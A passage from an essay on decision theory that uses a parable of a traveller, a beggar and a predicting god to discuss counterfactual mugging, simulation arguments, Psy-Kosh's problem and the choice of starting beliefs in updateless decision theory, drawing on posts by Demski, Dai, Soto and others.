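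Other problems need more elaborate models. In one of their problems, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to betray the other. Theodora, who takes a drug that wipes her memory, decides twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She is the twin mentioned earlier, who stays somewhat indecisive however firm Dorothea is. Dorothea can account for this indecision by supposing that at each waking, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Six simulated Dorotheas and one real one then face the decision, so Dorothea should think she has only a one in seven chance of being the real one.

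In this model, Theodora does not simply do what a simulated Dorothea chooses. Cooper and colleagues handle this with transformation functions. The agent thinks they might be some other part of the situation, such as a twin or a predictor, and the transformation function gives the probability of each thing that part might do, given the agent's choice. For a god who is right three times in four, the traveller might suppose that if they are the god's prediction, giving makes the god pay with probability 3/4 and refusing does so with probability 1/4.

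Cooper and colleagues use this apparatus to prove results about ratifiable policies, whose acts still look best to a causal theorist who follows them. If applying some rule to a fixed number of simulated acts reproduces the dependence exactly, which is possible only for certain polynomials, the best ex ante policy is always ratifiable. If the dependence is continuous, one can approximate it with more and more simulations, and some ratifiable policies of the approximate problems approach the best ones. If the dependence also has a slope everywhere, no approximation is necessary. The agent can use a method they call generalised generalised thirding, which weights the chance of being each part of the situation by how strongly that part responds to the agent's policy. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value.

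On the road, the condition is simple. Let F(x) be the chance that the god pays a traveller who gives with probability x, and F′(x) the rate at which that chance rises with x. A causal traveller who uses this method finds giving better than keeping the penny when

pR × F′(x) > (1 − p)c.

If the god pays in proportion to how often the traveller gives, F′(x) is 1 everywhere, and this is the dawn condition again.

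The theorems guarantee that the best policy is ratifiable, but other policies may be ratifiable too. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88. This is ratifiable, but so are never cooperating and cooperating with probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. The same problem can arise on the road. If the god runs two simulations and pays only if both give, then F(x) is x², and its slope is zero for a traveller who never gives. A simulated traveller who expects the other simulation to refuse sees no point in giving, so a causal theorist who has settled on refusing will keep refusing.

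The method also fails when the god's response jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with a jump, no acceptable set of beliefs makes the best policy ratifiable. A set of beliefs is acceptable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of themselves that might exist and none to being in a situation that cannot arise, and if the beliefs don't depend on the payoffs.

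This can happen with the god who pays everyone who gives at least half the time. The best policy with this god is to toss a fair coin. A causal theorist will toss a coin over the penny only if giving and keeping it look equally good, so the chance of influencing the god must seem worth exactly a penny. That chance is worth more if the god pays a more valuable coin, but the theorist's beliefs about it may not change to compensate. Beliefs that make giving and keeping look equally good when the god's coin is worth 1,000 pennies will not do so when it is worth 2,000.

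The results also require the copies to randomise independently. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor runs a simulation of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the real agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random is best. If their coins must land the same way, the best policy is to take neither box. But whatever the agent expects the simulation to do, one of the boxes looks worth paying for.

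It is less clear that the traveller ought to hold such beliefs. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, which is an unusual way to arrive at a belief. Their general method also allows more than one set of weights. With even odds and an infallible god, a traveller who always gives might put the chance of being the god's prediction at 1/2. They could also put it at 10/11, if they suppose that refusing would lower the chance of payment by only a tenth. Both lead the traveller to give, and nothing on the road favours one over the other. Beliefs about where one is are not usually this flexible.

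### Gods who do not simulate, and simulations who do not care

A god may be able to predict what the traveller will do without simulating a person who could wonder whether they were real. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested that predicting a decision might be as easy as checking which decision theory someone follows. If the god predicts by reading the traveller's face or asking the neighbours, the traveller has no reason to doubt that the beggar is real.

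Cooper and colleagues reply that the traveller might identify with the prediction anyway. They suggest that if something is certain to act exactly as I do, perhaps I should treat it as an exact copy of me. This goes considerably further than the original argument, in which the simulation has experiences just like the traveller's. A prediction could be just the word "gives" written in a god's ledger, which matches what a giver does but has no experience of seeing a beggar.

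Their reason for taking the step is that if you can only be someone who sees exactly what you see, small differences stop your choices from matching the best plan. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. Similarly, a traveller who knows that the god always simulates a lame beggar, and who sees a blind one, knows that they are not being simulated.

If the traveller does not know how the god works, even a slight suspicion that it predicts by simulation can give a reason to give. Let s be the probability that a god predicts by simulation, and suppose that other gods are just as accurate. Giving is then better for a causal traveller when psR is greater than (1 − p)c. With the usual figures, s need only exceed 0.001, so a real traveller with stakes like these would have to be very confident that gods do not simulate for the argument to fail. But an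 author can stipulate that gods never simulate. The argument then no longer applies, and the puzzle remains because the giving policy is worth just as much at dawn.

The other objection is that a simulation that cares only about itself has no reason to give. The gold goes to someone outside, and the simulation may cease to exist as soon as the god has its answer. If the god lets it go on living in its simulated Greece, it even has a reason to keep its simulated penny.

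Whether a selfish simulation would care about the real traveller depends on what selfishness means. Suppose the traveller is Nikias of Corinth. If he wants Nikias of Corinth to be rich, the simulation has the same desire, and only the real traveller can satisfy it. If he wants "that I should be rich", the simulation wants riches for itself. Most people's self-interest seems to be of the second kind, though we rarely need to distinguish the two.

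Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* reacted to this very differently. One thought a simulated person's main aim should be to make Omega stop, because it was creating and killing copies. Another imagined being a program that Omega had copied onto 10,000 memory sticks. Omega would destroy all the sticks in an hour and double the program's computing power in exchange, which did not trouble this commenter. A third would have been terrified to wake up on one of those sticks.

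At dawn, travellers have a reason to make sure that any simulations of them will care about the original, because doing so will make them richer. But a simulation that gives for this reason is honouring an arrangement that suited someone else earlier, and the simulation argument was supposed to avoid that kind of appeal. With these stakes, though, the simulation need not care very much. If it values the real traveller's pennies at a fraction w of its own, the condition becomes pswR > (1 − p)c, so with even odds, sw must exceed 0.001.

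### Psy-Kosh's problem

A puzzle by a writer known as Psy-Kosh produces a similar conflict without simulations or predictors. In the version given in *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who want to help children in Africa sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. The organiser randomly picks one of them as a decider if the coin lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. Each decider knows only that they have been picked, and must say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the organiser gives a charity $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If they all say nay, the charity gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

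The group should agree beforehand to say nay, because a policy of saying yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, compared with $700 for nay. But if you then learn that you are a decider, the coin is 90% likely to have landed tails, since you had a 0.9 chance of being a decider after tails and a 0.1 chance after heads. The expected donation if everyone says yea is now 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, so yea looks better.

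One reader argued that this sum leaves out the cases where you are not a decider. In those cases, the coin is 90% likely to have landed heads, and a policy of yea is worth only $190. You are a decider half the time, so yea is worth ($910 + $190)/2 = $550 on average. Another reader argued that nine deciders should not each take credit for the whole donation. If they divide it, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to each decider and nay is worth $140, so nay ranks higher, as it did originally.

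A third approach holds the others' choices fixed. If you expect any other deciders to say yea, yea is worth $910 and nay $70. If you expect them to say nay, nay is worth $700 and yea $10. Matching the answer you expect from the others pays more in both cases, so a group that has settled on either answer will stay with it, much as Dorothea can settle on the wrong policy. Armstrong (2011) bases a theory for such problems on what he calls self-confirming linkings, beliefs about how people's decisions are connected that come true if everyone holds them. He recommends the theory for the gains it makes possible and does not claim that it is ideal.

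Saying nay has the same structure as giving the beggar a penny. Compared with yea, it gives the charity $300 less after tails and $600 more after heads. Before the toss, a decider therefore expects nay to gain the charity 0.5 × $600 − 0.5 × $300 = $150. After updating, the decider expects it to lose the charity 0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $600 = $210.

The organiser could instead pick a larger share of the group as deciders after tails and a smaller share after heads. If 99% are deciders after tails and 1% after heads, the expected advantage of nay before the toss is still $150, but to a decider it looks like an expected loss of $291. In the limit, the organiser asks everyone after tails and nobody after heads, so a decider knows that the coin landed tails and that saying nay costs $300. After heads, the organiser has to predict what the group would have said to work out the donation. This is counterfactual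 mugging, with a price of $300 and a prize of $600.

Someone who thinks the group should stick to nay however close it comes to the limit needs a reason to change their mind at the limit, and the second reader's explanation provides one. Suppose the organiser asks 999 of 1,000 people after tails and one after heads. If the deciders divide the donation, nay is better by 30 cents for each of them, because the rare decider after heads has the whole $600 to themselves. If the organiser instead asks all 1,000 after tails and nobody after heads, that decider no longer exists, and nay is worse by 30 cents. An explanation that averages over policies, like the first reader's, carries over to the limit without a jump, but someone who refuses the beggar already rejects that averaging.

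The members of the group also want the same thing, unlike the selfish traveller and a counterpart. Even here, one reader thought that both answers might be correct at the time people give them, if they care much more about the children in their own quantum branch than about those in others. Another reader proposed a variant with no common purpose, in which a coin toss decides which of two people who do not care about each other will be asked for $100. If that person pays, the other receives $10,000. Before the toss, both would gladly sign a contract to pay if asked. Without a contract, the person who loses the toss will keep the $100, even though in this case a real person goes without the $10,000.

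## Which starting beliefs the plan should be judged by

An updateless traveller gives to the beggar because giving is the best policy by their starting beliefs. So far those beliefs have come from the story, in which the traveller at dawn knows the odds but not the result. But which policy is "best in advance" depends on the moment and the beliefs we judge it by, and different choices of these can change whether the traveller should give the penny.

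### This morning, birth, or before all evidence

Suppose chance decided last night who would be on the road today, and at breakfast in their inn the beggar told the traveller where he would be standing at noon. After that conversation, the traveller gives a god zero probability, so the policy of giving is worth −1 penny by his current beliefs. It is worth 499.5 pennies by yesterday's beliefs, with the usual figures. A traveller who adopted von Korff's protocol yesterday will therefore give, but one who adopted it this morning after breakfast will not.

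Defenders of giving will prefer to judge the plan by the traveller's beliefs from yesterday, but only because the traveller then knew the odds and not the result. If a seer had revealed the result a month ago, the defenders would have to choose an even earlier time. Nesov's chooser heard about the game and the result together, so they never knew the odds without knowing the result. Abram Demski points out that people who apply an updateless rule to that puzzle construct the starting beliefs themselves. They know from the puzzle that the coin landed tails, and they set the probability of tails back to one half.

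We could judge the plan by the beliefs a person had at birth. Nobody can have warned a newborn about the beggar, but a newborn has no opinion about how common gods are, and a child's first opinions may be foolish. Meacham's alternative is to use the beliefs a person ought to have with no evidence. This removes the accidents of upbringing, but we then need a way to choose probabilities without evidence. One familiar method gives every possibility the same probability. A god then has a probability of one half if the possibilities are a god and a beggar, but one third if we add an empty road.

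An early standpoint does not require the traveller to disregard everything they have since learned about gods. A policy can be conditional, such as "give to a beggar if you have heard reports of gold coins". Suppose that before all evidence, there is a probability g that the traveller lives in a land where gods come on half of all days. People hear reports of gold in every such land, and also in a fraction t of lands without gods. The conditional policy is then worth

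g × 499.5 − (1 − g)t.

If g is 1 in 1,000 and t is 1 in 100, this is about 0.49 pennies a day, so the traveller should give after hearing the reports, even though gods seemed very unlikely at first. Someone who updated on the reports but not on seeing the beggar would weigh the two kinds of land in the same ratio and reach the same verdict. The early and late standpoints agree because giving after hearing reports has no effect in lands where nobody hears any. The two standpoints can disagree when someone in one branch responds to what the traveller would do in another.

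### A god who rewards refusers

Now add a rival god, whom the traveller meets with probability r and who pays S to anyone who would have refused a beggar. The original god still comes with probability p and pays R to givers, so the traveller meets a beggar with probability 1 − p − r. The giving policy is worth pR − (1 − p − r)c, and the refusing policy, which used to be worth nothing, is worth rS. Giving is better when

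pR − (1 − p − r)c > rS.

If the gods are equal and opposite, r equals p and S equals R. Their payments cancel, leaving

−(1 − 2p)c > 0,

which is false if there are any beggars at all. Refusing is then the better policy, if only by the price of the pennies. With a third of days going to each god and a third to beggars, giving is worth 333 pennies a day and refusing about 333.3. Someone who treated the three possibilities alike because they had no evidence would arrive at exactly this result.

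However, a small difference in how often the two gods come can decide whether giving is better. If the prizes are equal and beggars come on half of all days, giving is better when the original god's share of days exceeds the rival's by more than 0.0005. A rare rival can still make refusing better if its prize is large enough. If the original god comes on half of all days and the rival on one day in 1,000, refusing is better once the rival's prize exceeds about 500 gold coins.

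Readers of Nesov's post invented a similar rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. One of them imagined a magic box that releases either No-mega or Omega. Before anyone opens the box, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 if Omega is inside, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 if No-mega is. Paying is the better policy only if the probability of No-mega is below about 33%.

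Another reader replied that the two beings are not equally likely, because Omega almost certainly exists once it is standing in front of you, while No-mega is as unlikely as before. The traveller can similarly say that von Korff's story contains only one of the two gods.

Someone who updates on what they see can easily give this reply, but they would refuse to pay anyway. An updateless chooser needs the reply but may not be able to use it, because Omega's arrival does not change the weight they give to any branch. If Omega and No-mega were equally unlikely before either appeared, they still count equally, and refusing beats paying by $10,000 to $4,950.

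Whether old possibilities do any harm depends on which behaviour the rival responds to. Suppose the traveller's starting beliefs give equal weight to living in Attica and living in Boeotia. The original god comes on half of all days in Attica, and the rival comes on half of all days in Boeotia. Each god pays 1,000 pennies. The traveller then learns for certain that they are in Attica.

If the Boeotian god responds to what the traveller would do with a beggar in Boeotia, the best policy is to give in Attica and refuse in Boeotia, which is worth 499.75 pennies a day by the starting beliefs. But if the Boeotian god responds to what the traveller would do in Attica, no policy can please both gods. Refusing in Attica is then worth 250 pennies and giving there is worth 249.75, so an updateless traveller in Attica will refuse beggars because of a god they know they will never meet.

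The traveller can therefore dismiss the rival as far-fetched only if it was already unlikely under the starting beliefs. This is easy if the plan is judged from dawn, since the traveller knows by then which gods there are. Someone who judges the plan from before any evidence has to show that gods who reward givers were more likely from the beginning.

### Lizard World

Demski argued in 2024 that this is a general weakness of updateless rules. In his example, a person's starting beliefs assign a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire people who update on what they observe, and richly reward anyone whose policy is to act like one. An updateless person on Earth can see that there are no lizards, but will still refuse to pay Omega if the lizards' reward is large enough, because refusing is part of the policy the lizards would have rewarded.

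The traveller can calculate how large the reward must be. If Lizard World has weight l and the lizards pay L pennies, refusing beggars is better when

lL > (1 − l) × 499.5.

If l is one half, any reward above 499.5 pennies is enough, but if l is one in a million, the reward has to be about 500 million pennies. Both figures would stay the same even after forty years on the roads of Greece without a sign of a lizard.

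Demski thinks that people who say an updateless chooser pays Omega are assuming that nothing else in its starting beliefs interferes. That is a large assumption, because people can learn what kind of world they are in only if their starting beliefs leave room for many possibilities, some of which will be like Lizard World.

A reader objected that there might be just as many Anti-Lizard Worlds, whose inhabitants reward the opposite behaviour. If the two kinds cancelled out exactly, the choice would again depend on the original god, and the traveller would give. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often such worlds would take control, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

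Wei Dai asked why this was a special problem for updateless rules. Someone who updates in the ordinary way might start out confident that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples, and would then avoid apples for life. Sensible starting beliefs would give such gods very little weight, and Dai saw no reason why they should not give the lizards very little weight too.

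Demski answered that updateless rules have both problems, and that the lizards are harder to get rid of. A person who updates can lose confidence in a god whose predictions fail, while for an updateless person only the starting weight matters. Dai's apple god makes no predictions about this life, so evidence may never count against him. But evidence does rule out Lizard World for anyone living on Earth, and an updateless person must still act on the possibility of Lizard World. Dai is right that both kinds of reasoner need sensible starting beliefs, but the updateless one depends on them more.

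Dai considers the choice of starting beliefs an unsolved philosophical problem. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he also said he was unsure whether updateless decision theory was on the right track.

### Letting the starting beliefs change

One response is to keep judging policies by starting beliefs but let people revise those beliefs. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider people who have not thought of a possibility, rather than people who have thought of it and found it unlikely.

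In their example, Alice plays Chicken with a predictor, who works out what she will do and then moves first. Each can dare or swerve. Alice loses 10 if both dare, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. She plans to dare whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead, the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and dare no matter what.

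A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset and follows the policy that is best given that probability. If the probability is 1 in 5 and she always dares, she loses 10 against a crazy predictor and nothing against a sane one, so she loses 2 on average. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, she loses 1 against either kind, because a sane predictor will foresee this and dare. She therefore swerves, as she would for any probability above 1 in 10.

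Alice only gives a starting probability to a possibility she had left out. This isn't updating in the usual sense, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence that this predictor is crazy.

The drawback is that other people can manipulate her. A sane predictor can dare just to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she will then back down. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can both always choose the policy that is best by the revised beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to choose that policy and accept the risk.

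An open-minded traveller runs the same risk. Anyone who wanted the traveller to stop giving could tell them about a god who pays refusers handsomely. The traveller would then have to work out how likely they should have thought such a god was, and might stop giving.

But becoming aware of new possibilities does not rule out Lizard World, because it was among the possibilities from the start. Demski would also let people revise their starting beliefs as they get a better idea of which ones they should have had. A traveller could then decide that Lizard World never deserved any weight. One of the three who proposed open-mindedness replied that they too had meant to include such reflection.

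Demski uses a repeated version of counterfactual mugging to suggest that old branches should eventually stop counting. Omega tosses a single coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100 every week forever. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless chooser never stops paying. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week, many people who were happy to pay at first would feel foolish. Some readers were untroubled, and one thought the case was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

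Demski's proposal of eventual learning would allow people to stop following the plan. At each time t, they choose the policy that is best by the beliefs P_f(t) they held at an earlier time f(t). As t increases, f(t) grows without limit.

For example, the traveller might always use the beliefs they held a week ago. If chance decides each morning who will come, this traveller always gives, because a week ago they did not know who would come today. If a single toss means they will meet a beggar every day, they give seven pennies and then stop. They would also stop acting on the possibility of Lizard World a week after ruling it out.

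Stopping lowers the traveller's expected winnings if a god would have paid for each day on which they would have given. Judged in advance, a traveller who gives for seven days and then stops expects 3,496.5 pennies, while one who never stops expects 499.5 for every day of their life. The proposal also doesn't specify the length of the delay. With no delay, f(t) equals t, and the traveller keeps the penny today. Demski offered eventual learning to show what updateless rules lack, but did not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

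Another of Demski's suggestions is to treat the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times, always using the same coin. Instead of averaging your final wealth in the two branches, you choose the number of payments that makes the product of the two amounts largest:

| Times you pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
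| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under this method, you pay twice and then refuse. But the product represents a fair bargain only if both branches would have nothing without an agreement. Each would actually keep its $500, so the tails branch would have no reason to agree to any payment. Demski recognises that this branch gets nothing in return, and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

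A traveller who lets the standpoint move forward will also wish, at the beginning, to stop it from moving. An imaginary critic in Demski's post argues that anyone who departs from a fully updateless rule has a reason to turn themselves back into someone who follows it. Demski replied that nobody had yet proved that fully updateless agents would choose to stay as they are. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

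Results like these depend on assumptions about how earlier and later choices are connected. A reader of the 2024 post argued that a later choice might be correlated with facts that the earlier choice to adopt the rule was not, which would give the earlier self a reason to change the rule. Demski agreed that a proof would probably have to assume that this doesn't happen.

Work on the compromise continues. The topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It also lists Demski's November 2025 post, *Geometric UDT*.

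### When a digit of pi decides who comes

In all these cases, the traveller could have met someone else. Suppose instead that a god comes if a distant digit of pi is odd and a beggar comes if it is even. At dawn, the traveller has not calculated the digit and considers odd and even equally likely, so the giving policy is worth 499.5 pennies. By noon, the traveller has met a beggar and worked out that the digit is even, so a god could never have come that day.

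*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* presents an argument for giving even so. Suppose a computer program has to write a second program, which will face counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The first program cannot calculate the digit, but the second can. The first receives all the winnings and bears all the losses, and only has to decide whether the second should pay when asked. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the first program assigns equal probability to odd and even, it should accept.

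If the first program would make the same choice for itself, it must pay after calculating that the digit is even, and must still pay once that fact is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this startling because it means making sacrifices for the sake of worlds that could not exist.

One reader saw no important difference between the two kinds of ignorance. Suppose an ordinary fact about the world is locked in a safe, and you can work out the combination by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then feels just like not knowing the solution.

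Another reader thought the difference mattered a great deal. An updateless rule starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. An ordinary observation shows you where in that collection you are, but a calculation can show that some of the worlds never belonged in it. On this view, a traveller who meets a beggar after a coin toss has learned which branch they are in, while one who calculates the digit has learned that there was only one branch. The reader concluded that the traveller should probably not pay in the mathematical case.

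We also need to say how much mathematics the standpoint includes, because the dawn traveller favours giving due to what they had not yet calculated. The usual laws of probability require the beliefs a person ought to have with no evidence to include every truth of mathematics. On those beliefs, the probability of a god is zero from the start and the giving policy is worth −1 penny. The traveller therefore has to lack mathematical knowledge as well as evidence to favour giving. Demski finds paying compelling when the bet depends on a very distant digit of pi, but less so for digits closer to the beginning. Few people could take seriously a plan that depended on their not knowing that pi begins with 3.

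It is unclear what the god is predicting. If the digit is odd, the god must work out what the traveller would have done after calculating that it was even, but a correct calculation would have shown that it was odd. One suggestion is that the god should pay if the shortest proof that "if the digit is even, the traveller gives" is shorter than the shortest proof that "if the digit is even, the traveller refuses". A reader objected that some digits might have very short proofs, which would make the comparison depend on the digit instead of on the traveller's character.

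A reader of a post by Martín Soto proposed a compromise of updating on calculations but not on observations. A traveller who follows this rule gives the penny when chance has decided who comes, but keeps it after calculating that the digit is even. The reader's main reason was that nobody would then have an incentive to avoid thinking clearly. The rule does badly when mathematical facts decide who pays, but the reader expected such cases to be rare and thought people could commit in advance when one arose.

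In those rare cases, however, the rule gives people an incentive not to think. Travellers who calculate the digit will refuse the beggar, so at dawn every traveller has the same reason to avoid calculating it that the refuser had for buying a blindfold.

Soto raised a different objection, that no sharp line separates calculation from observation. This might matter in the traveller's case, because anyone who knows the arrangement can infer from seeing the beggar that the digit is even, just as surely as by calculating it. They could also look the digit up in a table. The reader replied that the rule can count as calculation whatever a person works out internally. But then a traveller who calculates the digit keeps the penny, while one who looks it up gives the penny away.

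### Committing before thinking

In the February 2024 post, Soto argued that updatelessness does not solve most problems. Soto was writing for people who expect highly advanced AI systems to avoid conflict by being updateless, but the argument applies to anyone who deals with others who can predict them.

Soto's main example is again a game of Chicken. If you wait to see whether the other player is aggressive and back down if they are, a player who knows this will be aggressive. You might do better by committing to be aggressive whatever you learn. Even thinking carefully about the other player could weaken your position, if concluding that they won't back down would make you back down. This pushes you to commit early, while you still know very little. If both players start out confident that the other will back down, both commit to being aggressive and they crash.

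According to Soto, people therefore face a trade-off. Letting your acts depend on new information helps you respond to the world, but it also gives others a way to influence you. You can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision will depend on what you have learned. Many rules lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and Soto sees no general way to choose among them.

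Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness, as he understood it, did not mean refusing to learn or fearing information. For an updateless person, learning means responding to new information as their past self would have wanted. They should never need to remain ignorant, unless someone perversely punishes them for what they know even though the punisher also loses by it.

On von Korff's road, Yudkowsky is right. Unlike the refuser, an updateless traveller has no need of a blindfold.

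Soto accepted that describing updateless people as scared of information was a caricature. He replied that the real choice is whether to let a future act depend on a piece of information, and that people with different starting beliefs will choose differently. Each may follow the policy that looks best by their own starting beliefs and still end up in a conflict that all of them wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky's definition of learning does not prevent this, because it leaves open what the past self would have wanted.

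Von Korff's traveller avoids this difficulty only because the god's terms are fixed. Suppose a god who wanted beggars to receive as much as possible could set the price after studying the traveller. With even odds and a coin worth 1,000 pennies, a traveller who accepts any favourable gamble will agree to give a beggar up to 999 pennies, for an average gain of half a penny a day. A traveller who had already committed to giving no more than one penny might get better terms. But if the god had also committed to demanding 999, the beggars would get at most a penny and the traveller would get no gold.
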